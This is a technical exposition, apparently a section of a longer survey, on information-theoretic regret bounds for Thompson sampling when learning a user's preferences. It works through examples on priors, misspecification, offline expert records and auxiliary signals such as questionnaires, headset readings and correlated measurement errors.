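The same problem affects A* when there are very many options. H(A*) grows with the number of options and is infinite on a continuum, such as every possible room temperature. The bound is then useless, and it can't show the effect of a signal, since infinity minus one bit is still infinity. Yet finding the exact optimum matters little here, because a person who likes 20.3 degrees best will hardly mind 20.4.

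Dong and Van Roy use rate-distortion theory, which measures how much information it takes to describe something to within a given error. They divide the possible values of θ into cells, so that treating any member of a cell as if it were another member of the same cell loses at most ε per round. Let ψ be the cell that contains the true θ. Then

BR(T) ≤ √( Γ · I(θ;ψ) · T ) + εT.

The information I(θ;ψ) is at most the logarithm of the number of cells. Smaller cells reduce the second term and increase the first.

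The proof compares Thompson sampling with an imaginary algorithm that draws only one or two representatives from each cell. Dong and Van Roy choose the representatives so that the imaginary algorithm gets no more reward than the real one and learns no more about ψ. A single representative might meet only one of these conditions, but a suitable mixture of two always meets both. The real algorithm's regret then exceeds the imaginary one's by at most ε per round, where the imaginary algorithm's regret is measured against its own coarser target. The ratio Γ in the formula belongs to the imaginary algorithm, so an upper bound for ordinary Thompson sampling cannot simply replace it. The learner runs ordinary Thompson sampling and doesn't need to know the cells.

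A lamp that can show any hue is a small worked example. Hues form a circle, and the person's ideal hue is equally likely to be any point on it. She accepts hue a with probability ½ + ½cos(φ), where φ is the angle between a and her ideal. She always accepts her ideal hue and accepts a random hue half the time on average, so choosing at random loses an expected 5,000 acceptances over 10,000 rounds. The acceptance rate is linear in the two coordinates of a, so d = 2 and the ceiling d/2 is 1. If we cut the circle into m equal arcs, two hues in the same arc are at most 2π/m apart, and confusing them loses at most ½(1 − cos(2π/m)) per round.

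| Arcs | Information to learn, ln m | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 nats (3.0 bits) | 144 | 1,464 | 1,609 |
| 32 | 3.47 nats (5.0 bits) | 186 | 96 | 282 |
| 100 | 4.61 nats (6.6 bits) | 215 | 10 | 224 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 nats (10.0 bits) | 263 | 0.1 | 263 |

The bound is lowest at about 90 arcs, where it is practically the same as at 100. With a shorter horizon, a coarser target is better. Over 100 rounds, about 26 arcs are best, and the bound is 19.5, compared with a loss of 50 from random choice.

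For any linear problem in which the options and the weights have length at most 1, Dong and Van Roy show that (1/ε + 1)^d cells are enough. This gives the bound d√(T ln(3 + 3√(2T)/d)), which does not depend on the number of options. For the lamp, the bound is 464, about twice the one from cutting up the circle directly, so a partition made for the specific problem can give a tighter bound.

Their proof covers finite sets of options, such as a very fine grid of hues. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to continuous sets, including cases where the difference in mean reward between two options is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) also covers continuous sets,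 but for a modified version of Thompson sampling.

Sometimes the algorithm needs to change as well as the proof. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* considers infinitely many options, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Trying an option once reveals its reward exactly. Ordinary Thompson sampling never picks the same option twice, because some untried option is always better than the best one found so far. The satisficing version also samples a value of θ, but if any option it has already tried is within a tolerance ε of the best option under that sample, it picks the earliest such option. With a random horizon averaging 10,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of 5,000, while the satisficing version with a tolerance of 0.01 has a regret of at most 100.

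### The signal model

The signal model p(z|θ) must give the probability of every reading of the auxiliary channel under every possible preference. For a signal that accompanies feedback, this is usually not enough, because the reading may also depend on the action a and the response y. The learner then needs p(z|θ,a,y), and the probability of seeing both response and reading is

p(y,z|θ,a) = p(y|θ,a) · p(z|θ,a,y).

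Suppose a camera reports whether the person looks pleased after each suggestion, and she looks pleased after 80% of acceptances and 20% of rejections, whatever her favourite is. The camera then gives only a noisy report of the response, which the assistant already has, so I(A*;Z|Y) is zero. An analyst who leaves out the responses finds that she looks pleased 53% of the time when the assistant suggests her favourite and 47% of the time otherwise, and wrongly concludes that the camera detects preferences. If the assistant treats the report as independent evidence, it counts the same response twice. For each suggestion of the favourite, it adds 0.0072 nats from the camera to the 0.0201 nats from the response, overstating its evidence by about 36%.

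The signal model must also include an assumption about whether the errors in repeated readings are independent. A badly fitted headset may produce the same error every time, and a hundred readings from it would then be worth far less than a hundred readings with independent errors. The effects of a wrong signal model are separate from those of a wrong prior.

Data for the signal model can come from calibration sessions with people whose preferences are already known, or from published studies. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, consider a choice among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, where the signal is a blood measurement taken before the trial. Published studies report how much patients differ in the rate at which they clear the drug and how precisely a few blood samples can estimate that rate. From these two figures,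 they calculate before treating any patients that the measurement can carry at most 0.77 of the 2.08 nats needed to identify the best dose.

The prior can also come from records of earlier users. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), Cai, Namkoong and colleagues train a model on past news articles to predict how readers will respond to a new article, given its headline and the responses so far. They prove that when a form of Thompson sampling uses this model, its regret depends on how well the model predicts the historical data.

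Such records must include several responses to the same item or from the same person. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same unknown side. Both are equally likely to land heads on the first toss, but only the second coin's first toss reveals how all later tosses will land. Likewise, a population of people who each have one favourite among the eight options accepts 46.25% of random suggestions. A data set with one response per person cannot distinguish this population from one in which everyone accepts each option 46.25% of the time and there is nothing to learn.

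### When the prior is wrong

Suppose an analyst uses the prior with 90% on option 1, but all eight favourites are equally common. The analyst will cap the value of any signal at 100, when the bound from the correct prior is 288, so a signal worth buying may look too expensive. The opposite mistake, using a uniform prior when 90% of people favour option 1, overstates how much a signal can save.

Even a correct prior guarantees little to any one person, because Bayesian regret is an average. Liu and Li (2015) point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that dividing the Bayesian bound by the prior probability of a particular θ gives a bound on the regret for that θ. This bound is 144/0.9 = 160 for someone whose favourite is option 1. For someone whose favourite is option 5, which has a prior probability of 1/70, it is about 10,000, more than the 1,000 that even the worst possible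 assistant would lose.

Liu and Li obtain sharper results for two options and two possible models. Let p be the prior probability of the true model. The worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They prove matching lower bounds, so regret does depend on p in this way. If the prior gives one model 99%, the worst-case regret is of order √(0.01T) for the people that model fits and √(T/0.01) for the rest, which is a hundred times as much, ignoring constants.

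Their lower-bound example for small p shows why. One option always has a mean of ½, and the other is slightly better or worse depending on the model. Only the second option provides evidence about which model is true, and a learner that assigns a high probability to that option being worse rarely tries it.

The proof uses a fact about Bayes' rule. If the true model is in the learner's class, the expected value of 1 divided by that model's posterior probability never changes, whatever the learner tries. For the person whose favourite is option 5, this quantity starts at 70 and still averages 70 after any number of rounds. The probability of option 5 therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever dropping to a tenth of its starting value. The learner is slow mainly because the starting probability is so low, rather than because misleading evidence lowers it further.

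We can estimate the delay in the running example. The assistant begins with odds of 63 to 1 in favour of option 1 over option 5, which is a natural log of 4.14. Each response to either option lowers the log odds by 0.020 on average, so it takes about 206 such responses to bring the odds level. Most of these responses come from suggesting option 1, and the assistant loses about 20 acceptances over this period. That loss is minor over 10,000 rounds, but if there were only 200 rounds, the assistant would barely have begun to switch to option 5.

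Shufaro, Benor and Mannor derive a lower bound on this initial loss. They take a prior that puts 80% on the wrong dose and a loss of 0.2 for each wrong dose given. Before the learner can identify the right dose with 99% confidence, it must lose at least 6.02, or about 30 wrong doses. At 90% confidence, the minimum is about 15 wrong doses. Their trial has only 12 treatment cycles, so on these figures a patient for whom the prior is wrong could finish treatment before the evidence corrects it.

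Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the damage over short horizons for any pair of priors and any set of actions. If Thompson sampling uses prior Q when the true prior is P, its expected reward changes by at most

2T² · TV(P,Q) · B.

TV(P,Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst mean reward. One factor of T appears because the two versions of the algorithm may choose differently in any round, and the other because one different choice can affect everything that follows. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the factor of T² is unavoidable for the worst priors.

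Since no algorithm can lose more than B per round, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2T). That limit is 5% for ten suggestions and 0.005% for 10,000. The bound therefore suits the setting Simchowitz and colleagues consider, where a system interacts briefly with many users and estimates the prior from earlier ones. If the assistant knows the favourites of 10,000 previous users, the shares it observes will be at an average distance of about 1.3% from the true prior. Over ten suggestions to a new user, this error reduces the number of acceptances by at most 0.26.

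Whether the harm fades with time depends on the task. For a learner that only predicts, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong prior Q adds at most D(P‖Q) to the total prediction error, however many predictions it makes. If P is uniform and Q puts 90% on option 1, this bound is 1.65 nats, or less than 0.0002 nats per prediction over 10,000 predictions. Such a learner receives the same outcomes whatever its prior, but a bandit learner whose prior rates an option as poor avoids that option and misses the evidence that would correct the prior.

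*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) gives a regret bound with a per-round penalty for an imperfect model, and this penalty does not shrink as the horizon T grows. The paper cites Cai and colleagues for a proof that such a penalty is unavoidable in general. It also notes that the usual guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a diffuse prior, which makes the learner try every option often enough. The unavoidable penalty is compatible with eventual recovery from any fixed prior that gives the truth some probability, because the worst prior can be different for each horizon.

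In the running example, a uniform prior is the safe choice. Thompson sampling then starts with the same beliefs about all eight options, so its expected regret is the same whichever one is the favourite. The bound of 288 therefore holds for every person and for any true distribution of favourites. A more confident prior can lower average regret, but this guarantee then no longer holds.

A uniform prior cannot help if the truth lies outside the model class. Suppose a person accepts her favourite option 40% of the time and every other option 30% of the time, but the assistant is certain the rates are 55% and 45%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds it gives the suggested option by 55/45, and each rejection divides them by the same amount. She rejects every option more often than she accepts it, so suggesting an option tends to lower its odds, and the assistant keeps switching to another. In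 the long run it suggests her favourite only two times in nine. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 780 acceptances, close to the 875 lost by choosing at random and far above the supposed limit of 288.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) says that how Thompson sampling behaves under such errors is poorly understood, and begins its analysis with two options. Here the assistant can correct the error simply by giving each option its own unknown acceptance rate. The class then includes this person, and the bound remains 288 on average over the new prior.

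The following table matches each kind of problem to a prior, a model class and a bound. The figures are for 10,000 rounds.

| Preference problem | Prior | Model class | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short menu of unrelated options | Uniform, or shares among earlier users | A separate, fixed acceptance rate for each option | √(½K · H(A*) · T); 288 for 8 equally likely options |
| Menu with known features | Gaussian or discrete prior on d weights; a wide one if in doubt | Mean reward linear in the features | √(½d · H(A*) · T); 144 for 8 equally likely options and d = 2 |
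| Continuous range of options | Any prior on weights of length at most 1 | Linear, with θ divided into cells of tolerance ε | √(½d · I(θ;ψ) · T) + εT; 224 for the lamp |
| Accepting a proposal or keeping the alternative | Any prior on weights of length at most 1 | Logistic, with known β and α above zero | (3d/α)√(T ln √(3 + 6βT/d)); 1,362 for d = 2, α = β = 1 |
| Best option changes with the context | N types of person, with shares from earlier users | Type and context together fix the acceptance rates | √(2KT ln N); 607 for 8 options and 10 equally likely types |
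| Endless options, where a good one is enough | Independent uniform rewards | Reward seen exactly on the first try | Square root of the average horizon, for satisficing Thompson sampling; 100 |

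## A signal received once, before learning begins

A questionnaire or headset session before the first suggestion changes only the assistant's prior, so the information-ratio bound still applies afterwards. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to show how much such a signal lowers the bound.

### The subtraction theorem

Let D be the data received before the first round, and suppose the learner runs Thompson sampling from the posterior given D. Averaged over everything D might turn out to be, its regret satisfies

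BR(T) ≤ C √( T · ( H(A*) − I(A*;D) ) ).

The constant C depends on the problem. It equals √Γ, where Γ is an upper bound on the information ratio that holds whatever the learner believes. For eight options with rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is 4, so C is 2.

The proof starts from one possible reading d of the data. Applying the earlier bound to the posterior after that reading gives

BR(T | D = d) ≤ √( Γ · H(A*|D = d) · T ),

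where H(A*|D = d) is the entropy left after reading d. Averaging over the possible readings gives

BR(T) ≤ E[ √( Γ · H(A*|D = d) · T ) ].

Jensen's inequality enters here. The square root is a concave function, so an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average:

BR(T) ≤ √( Γ · T · E[ H(A*|D = d) ] ).

The average entropy left is H(A*|D), which equals H(A*) − I(A*;D) by the definition of mutual information, and the theorem follows.

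Jensen's step doesn't loosen the bound if every reading leaves the same entropy, but otherwise it can loosen it a lot. Suppose a questionnaire reveals the favourite of one person in three, regardless of what it is, and nothing about anyone else's. It carries a third of 3 bits, or 1 bit, and the theorem gives a regret bound of 235 over 10,000 rounds. Without Jensen's step, the bound is zero for a third of people and 288 for the rest, which averages 192. An analyst who can list the possible readings should therefore average the bounds for each reading.

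### Learning from an expert's record

In the setting that Jarne Ornia and colleagues study, D is a list of N outcomes obtained by an expert who knows θ and always takes the best action. The learner sees the outcomes but not the actions. It has to work out which values of θ would make such outcomes likely for an agent acting optimally. The probability of the record is

p(D|θ) = Πₙ p( yₙ | θ, a*(θ) ),

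where a*(θ) is the best action under θ. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the posterior keeps only those values of θ whose best action has the observed distribution of outcomes. Their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior.

An expert's outcome carries no information about A* exactly when its distribution is the same whichever action is best. This happens in the eight-option example, where the person accepts the favourite 55% of the time whichever option it is. A million responses to a perfect assistant would contain zero bits about A* if the log left out what the assistant had suggested, but a single entry that included the suggestion would contain all 3 bits.

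The record becomes informative if the person accepts some favourites more often than others. Suppose they accept the favourite 55% of the time when it is among options 1–4 and 65% of the time when it is among options 5–8. The first outcome then carries 0.005 nats of information about which half contains the favourite. An endless record would identify the correct half, which is 1 bit of information, but could never provide more than that.

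Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested offline expert data on simulated problems with 500 candidate models and 50 actions. Each outcome was a whole number from −50 to 50, and the reward equalled the outcome. The learner began with a uniform prior over the models, one of which was true. They ran each scenario 50 times.

| How the models differed | Expert data | Effect on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
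| Same outcome distributions, assigned to different actions | Any amount | No improvement |
| Slightly different random distributions for every action | 2,000 outcomes | Almost zero regret from the start |
| As above, but the true model's best action always yields 2 | 1 outcome | Regret per round drops within a few rounds |
| Same as the previous row | 5 outcomes | Zero regret in every run |

A rough hand calculation reproduces the last two results. Under each of the other 499 models, an outcome of 2 has a probability of about 1/101. One such outcome therefore raises the true model's probability from 0.2% to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 95%, though few real records would be this informative.

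The experiments agree with the theorem at its two extremes, where the data carry no information or nearly all of it. They plot regret per round, so they do not show whether regret follows the square-root formula between those extremes. The theorem compares two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee lower regret. It therefore does not establish the claim in the paper's discussion that agents reduce their regret by exactly the amount of useful information in the data. The learner in these experiments also assumes that the expert is competent.

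Records that include the expert's choices can be far more useful, provided the learner treats the choices as evidence. In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) gave learners ten demonstrations, each an action and its reward, and then ran them for 1,000 rounds. One learner used the rewards but assumed the expert had chosen at random. Its regret fell only marginally, and the expert's quality made almost no difference. Another also modelled how well the expert knew the rewards and how consistently the expert acted on that knowledge. Its regret fell substantially, and fell more when the expert was more competent.

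The record can also consist of comparisons between options. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and Jain (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, use noisy preferences from an expert of unknown competence to start a form of Thompson sampling. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses the same algorithm. When the data set is very large and the expert almost never errs, the algorithm's regret bound is of order √(ln K + ln T), which hardly grows with the horizon T.

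### What one bit does to the bound

Two questionnaires for the eight-option assistant can carry the same amount of information and have different effects. The first names one option as the favourite. It is right 62.7% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other seven options. This accuracy corresponds to 1 bit. The named option then has a probability of 0.627 and each of the others 0.053. No option is ruled out, so the ceiling on Γ is still 4, and the bound falls from 288 to

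√(4 × 1.386 × 10,000) ≈ 235.

The second questionnaire reports without error which half of the menu holds the favourite. This is also 1 bit and also leaves 1.386 nats of entropy. But four options now have a probability of zero, so Thompson sampling will never suggest them. In the proof of the general ceiling, only four of the eight terms in the sum remain, and the ceiling falls from 4 to 2. The bound becomes

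√(2 × 1.386 × 10,000) ≈ 166.5.

The same bit takes 53 off the bound in the first case and 122 in the second.

When there are many options, lowering the ceiling helps much more than lowering the entropy. Hao and colleagues point out that H(A*) is never more than ln K, so reducing the entropy alone gives only a logarithmic improvement. If a signal narrows 1,000 equally likely films to 10, the lower entropy divides the bound by 1.7 and the lower ceiling divides it by a further 10.

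Real signals seldom rule out any action completely. Hao and colleagues deal with this by choosing a small set of actions that contains the best one with probability at least 1 − ε. They apply the information-ratio argument inside the set and add a separate term for the regret if the best action lies outside it. The set is used only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need to know it.

Their method improves on subtraction when the report on the halves is right 99% of the time. The report carries 0.64 nats, and subtraction with a ceiling of 4 gives a bound of 240. Their method restricts the main term to the reported half, which gives 170. The other half adds at most 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10, because each wrong suggestion adds 0.1 to the regret, and the total is 180. This added term grows in proportion to the horizon, so subtraction gives the smaller bound beyond about 500,000 rounds.

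### Information that the bound ignores

The theorem subtracts information about A*, which may be much less than the information about θ. Suppose the menu also has two unpopular options, each of which the person accepts either 20% or 30% of the time, with equal probability. A survey that reveals both rates carries 2 bits about θ and none about A*. The bound stays at 288, because Thompson sampling never suggests either option. The survey would not help the best possible policy either, because these options earn less than the other eight and responses to them carry no information about the favourite.

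Shufaro, Benor and Mannor make the related point that low prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. A model that overestimates every action's reward by the same amount can still recommend the right action, while a generally accurate model may rank two neighbouring actions in the wrong order.

The subtraction can also undervalue D, because it counts only what D reveals by itself and not how D helps the assistant interpret later feedback. For example, every response might come with a code word for the right half of the menu, with D as the key to the code. The theorem's bound would stay at 288, even though the assistant would learn the right half in the first round.

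### Does each further bit save more?

The curve √(H − I) becomes steeper as I grows. If the ceiling stays at 4, the first bit lowers the assistant's bound by 53, the second by 69 and the third by 166.5. The pattern is different if each bit rules out half of the remaining options and so lowers the ceiling.

| Bits received | Bound with the ceiling kept at 4 | Fall from the last bit | Bound with the ceiling updated | Fall from the last bit |
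|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | – | 288 | – |
| 1 | 235 | 53 | 166.5 | 122 |
| 2 | 166.5 | 69 | 83 | 83 |
| 3 | 0 | 166.5 | 0 | 83 |

With the updated ceiling, the first bit lowers the bound the most. The increasing returns in the first pair of columns therefore come partly from using a ceiling that is too high for the later bits.

Jensen's inequality can also make later bits appear more valuable than earlier ones. Suppose a questionnaire reveals the favourites of a fraction q of people and nothing about the rest. It provides 3q bits and multiplies the assistant's regret by exactly 1 − q, so every bit saves the same amount of regret. The theorem's bound instead falls as √(1 − q), which drops faster as q grows.

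With only two options, the lowest possible regret can be calculated exactly for noisy signals. Suppose the person accepts the favourite 55% of the time and the other option 45% of the time, and both options are equally likely to be the favourite. Rejecting one option is as good evidence as accepting the other, so the assistant learns the same amount from either suggestion and does best by always suggesting the likelier favourite. The balance of evidence follows a random walk, and the regret is 0.10 times the expected number of rounds in which the evidence points to the wrong option. The table compares this regret over 10,000 rounds with the bound, for a signal that names one option as the favourite.

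| Accuracy of the signal | Information | Lowest possible regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no signal) | 0 | 5.00 | 83 |
| 70% | 0.08 nats (0.12 bits) | 4.26 | 78 |
| 90% | 0.37 nats (0.53 bits) | 2.09 | 57 |
| 99% | 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) | 0.33 | 24 |

Regret here is nearly proportional to the remaining entropy. The 99%-accurate signal removes 92% of the entropy and 93% of the regret, but lowers the bound by only 72%. The regret saved per bit even falls slightly as accuracy rises, from 6.2 for accuracies up to 70% to 4.5 for those between 90% and 99%.

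Shufaro, Benor and Mannor's simulated chemotherapy trial also shows no sign of increasing returns. It covered 11 scored treatment cycles for each of 10,000 patients. A blood sample taken beforehand carried 0.18, 0.42 or 0.63 nats of information about the best dose, depending on the precision of the laboratory test. Average regret was 3.07 without the sample and 1.99, 1.66 and 1.36 with the three versions of it, reductions of 35%, 46% and 56%. The square-root formula predicts reductions of only 4%, 11% and 17%.

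Some of the first reduction may not be due to the blood sample, because the informed learners also had a prior fitted to 2,000 simulated patients, which the uninformed learner lacked. Across the three informed learners, regret fell at a steady rate of about 1.4 per nat. The square-root formula is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so these results can't distinguish it from a linear relationship.

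The reduction in the theorem's bound grows with the horizon, as √T, but in the two-option example the lowest regret without a signal would still be 5.00 if the assistant made suggestions forever, so no signal can save more than that. Similarly, in the bound from *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, a signal that narrows the prior reduces little besides the start-up term, and that saving does not grow with the horizon.

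The square root also appears in a lower bound. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor show that for any algorithm and a long enough horizon, there is a prior with regret of order at least √(KT(H − I)/ln K). With eight options, this differs from the upper bound by a factor of 1.44, ignoring constants. But the worst prior can change with the amount of remaining entropy, so the result does not describe how regret falls for one population as its signal improves.

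### Very weak signals

Economists have studied the same question for decisions made once. Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that, because free information never has negative value, useful information must in that case have increasing returns over some range.

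The two-option example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant makes a single suggestion, starting from a 70% belief that option 1 is the favourite. Suggesting option 1 has an expected loss of 0.03. A hint in favour of option 2 should change the suggestion only if hints are right more than 70% of the time. A hint with accuracy of 70% or less is worth nothing, even though one with 70% accuracy carries 0.07 nats (0.10 bits) of information. Above that threshold, a hint with accuracy q is worth 0.1 × (q − 0.7).

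By contrast, even the weakest signal lowers √(H − I). For the eight-option assistant, the first 0.01 nats lowers the bound by 0.7. The bound has increasing returns because of its square root, while the single decision has them because the evidence must cross a threshold to change the choice.

The threshold disappears if the assistant has no initial preference. With eight equally likely options and one round, a hint that names the right option 17.4% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected by chance, carries 0.01 nats. This is only 0.5% of the entropy, but following the hint removes 5.6% of the expected loss. The Radner–Stiglitz theorem does not apply here because one of its assumptions fails. *Another look at the Radner--Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2003) draws attention to this assumption, which is that some best choice varies continuously with the amount of information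 and ignores the signal when the signal is uninformative. When eight options are tied, even the slightest hint breaks the tie, so the best choice jumps to the option the hint names.

A signal's value depends on what kind of signal it is, as well as on how much mutual information it carries. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural way of quantifying information makes its value concave in every decision problem, while another almost never does. For the assistant with a 70% belief in option 1, a signal that reveals the favourite 11.4% of the time and is otherwise blank carries 0.07 nats, the same as the hint with 70% accuracy. In a single round, that signal is worth 0.0034, whereas the hint is worth nothing.

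Weak hints are more useful when choices repeat, because a hint can change the assistant's choice when later responses leave it nearly undecided. With two options, a hint that is right 55% of the time is exactly as informative as one response, so an assistant that receives it is always one round ahead in its learning. Over 10,000 rounds, the assistant avoids the first round's expected loss of 0.03, although the same hint would be worth nothing in a single round. The minimum useful accuracy is much lower than for a single round, but there is still a minimum. Starting from the 70% belief, a hint that is right less than about 51.1% of the time is worth nothing, because no sequence of acceptances and rejections brings the assistant close enough to a tie for the hint to change its choice.

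## A signal that arrives with every round of feedback

A signal that comes with every response, such as the response time, makes each suggestion more informative, so it affects the regret bound through the information ratio. It leaves H(A*), the assistant's starting uncertainty, at 2.08 nats, because none of it has arrived when learning begins. A questionnaire completed before the first suggestion does lower H(A*).

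### Two channels in the ratio

In each round the learner acts, sees the response Yₜ and then sees the reading Zₜ. With all information conditional on the chosen action, the chain rule gives an information ratio of

Γₜ = Δₜ² / ( Iₜ(A*;Yₜ) + Iₜ(A*;Zₜ|Yₜ) ).

The learner sees the reading only after making its choice, so at any given posterior Thompson sampling has the same expected regret Δₜ with or without it. The extra term in the denominator cannot raise the ratio. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the regret is at most √(Γ · H(A*) · T), where Γ is now an upper bound on the new ratio. If the signal adds at least c times as much information as the response does, whatever the learner currently believes, the regret bound is divided by √(1 + c).

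Suppose the weak hint from the single-round example, which names the favourite 17.4% of the time, now comes after every suggestion, with errors independent from round to round. In the first round, the response carries 0.0022 nats of information and the hint adds 0.01 nats. The squared regret is 0.0875² = 0.00766, so the hint lowers the ratio of squared regret to information from about 3.5 (0.00766/0.0022) to about 0.63 (0.00766/0.0122).

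### The ratio has to stay low

If the ratio never rose above 0.63, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be about 114, compared with 270 for the responses alone. But a low ratio in the first round doesn't guarantee this bound, because the proof in Russo and Van Roy requires that the ratio never exceed a fixed limit at any posterior the learner might reach. Some signals stop being informative before the learner has found the favourite.

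One example is a repeated report on which half contains the favourite. If each report is right about 57% of the time, this signal also adds 0.01 nats in the first round. Once the reports have made it certain which half contains the favourite, further reports add nothing, although four candidates remain. Except in the first row, the next table shows Thompson sampling's ratio when the remaining candidates are equally likely and all lie in the same half.

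| Candidates left | Responses only | With the hint | With the report on the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

With the hint, the first round has the highest ratio of any posterior, so the bound of 114 is valid. With the report on the halves, the ceiling must be at least 1.5, so the bound is at least 177. A sensor that worked only in the first round would leave the ceiling at 3.5. An analyst who measures a signal's information in a short pilot and uses the result in the bound for the whole horizon is assuming that the ratio is highest in the first round, as it is with the hint.

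### Two readings with correlated errors

The size of the extra term, I(A*;Z|Y), depends heavily on how the errors in the two channels are related, as a Gaussian example shows.

Let u be the person's utility for an option, with prior variance v. The learner gets two readings of it, Y = u + e₁ and Z = u + e₂. The errors are Gaussian with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. Part of Z's error is predictable from Y's error:

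e₂ = k·e₁ + w, with k = ρσ₂/σ₁,

where w is independent of e₁ and has variance σ₂²(1 − ρ²). Subtracting kY from Z removes the shared error and leaves

Z − kY = (1 − k)u + w.

This remainder contains everything that Z adds to Y. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and independent Gaussian evidence adds precision. After Y alone, the precision of u is 1/v + 1/σ₁². The remainder adds (1 − k)²/(σ₂²(1 − ρ²)). The entropy of a Gaussian falls by half the logarithm of the factor by which its precision rises, so

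I(u;Z|Y) = ½ ln( 1 + (1 − k)² / [ σ₂²(1 − ρ²)(1/v + 1/σ₁²) ] ).

The second reading adds no information if and only if k = 1, or equivalently ρ = σ₁/σ₂, because Z is then Y plus unrelated noise. Equally noisy readings meet this condition only when their errors are identical, but a noisier second reading meets it at a correlation below 1. With v = 1 and σ₁ = 1, Y carries 0.347 nats of information about u, and Z adds the following amounts.

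| Correlation of the errors | Added by an equally noisy reading (σ₂ = 1) | Added by a noisier reading (σ₂ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.458 nats (0.66 bits) | 0.255 nats (0.37 bits) |
| 0 | 0.203 nats (0.29 bits) | 0.059 nats (0.08 bits) |
| 0.5 | 0.077 nats (0.11 bits) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 nats (0.02 bits) | 0.176 nats (0.25 bits) |

A second signal can still be useful when its errors are highly correlated with those of the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the noisier reading adds three times as much as it would with independent errors, because the learner can use the gap between the readings to estimate the error in Y. If the correlation were 1, Z would be u + 2e₁, and 2Y − Z would give u exactly. The learner must know the correlation to do this, and the correlation is harder to estimate than the noise in each channel.

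These figures measure information about the utility, but the ratio uses information about the best action, A*. Suppose the person's only alternative has a known utility of zero, so A* depends on the sign of u. With independent errors and σ₂ = 1, Y provides 0.193 nats about A* and Z adds 0.089 nats, less than half of the 0.203 nats it adds about u.

Errors can also be correlated between rounds, as with the badly fitted headset mentioned earlier. If readings of the same utility are equally noisy and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, then n readings are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred readings are worth 1.98 independent ones, and taking more can never raise that above two. Each new reading soon adds almost nothing, and the ratio rises back towards its value without the signal.

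### When one choice reveals the outcomes of others

Some signals show how the person would have responded to options the assistant did not suggest. If the assistant sees all eight outcomes in the first round, the outcome of its own suggestion provides 0.0022 nats and the other seven add 0.0153. The ratio is then 0.44, just under the upper bound of 1/2 for this kind of feedback.

We can adapt the proof of the general ceiling to cases in between. Divide the options into c groups, and suppose that choosing any option reveals the outcomes of its whole group. Let β(C) be the posterior probability that the favourite is in group C, and I(C) the information in that group's outcomes. Thompson sampling chooses from group C with probability β(C), so the expected information gain g is the sum of β(C)I(C) over the groups. By Pinsker's inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz, each group's terms in the formula for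 Δ add up to at most √(½β(C)I(C)). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again across the c groups gives Δ² ≤ (c/2)g, so Γ is at most c/2.

| Groups among the eight options | Ceiling on Γ | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 groups of one | 4 | 288 |
| 4 groups of two | 2 | 204 |
| 2 groups of four | 1 | 144 |
| 1 group of eight | 1/2 | 102 |

In practice, similarities rarely divide options so neatly. Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, represent similarities as a graph in which a link between two options means that choosing one gives a good enough estimate of the other's reward. For example, a click on one advertisement for a Hawaiian holiday suggests that the user would have clicked on a similar one. They make no assumption about how the rewards arise, so an adversary may set the rewards. Regret is the shortfall against the best single option in hindsight.

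Regret in their setting depends on the graph's independence number α, the size of the largest set of options with no links between them. When links work in both directions and side observations are exact, their algorithm has regret of at most √(3αT ln K). For eight options over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 706 with no links and 250 when every pair of options is linked. Both figures are higher than the Bayesian ones, but they hold even against an adversary. Mannor and Shamir also prove a lower bound of 0.06√(αT) for long enough horizons, so the best achievable regret is √(αT) up to a constant and a factor of √(ln K).

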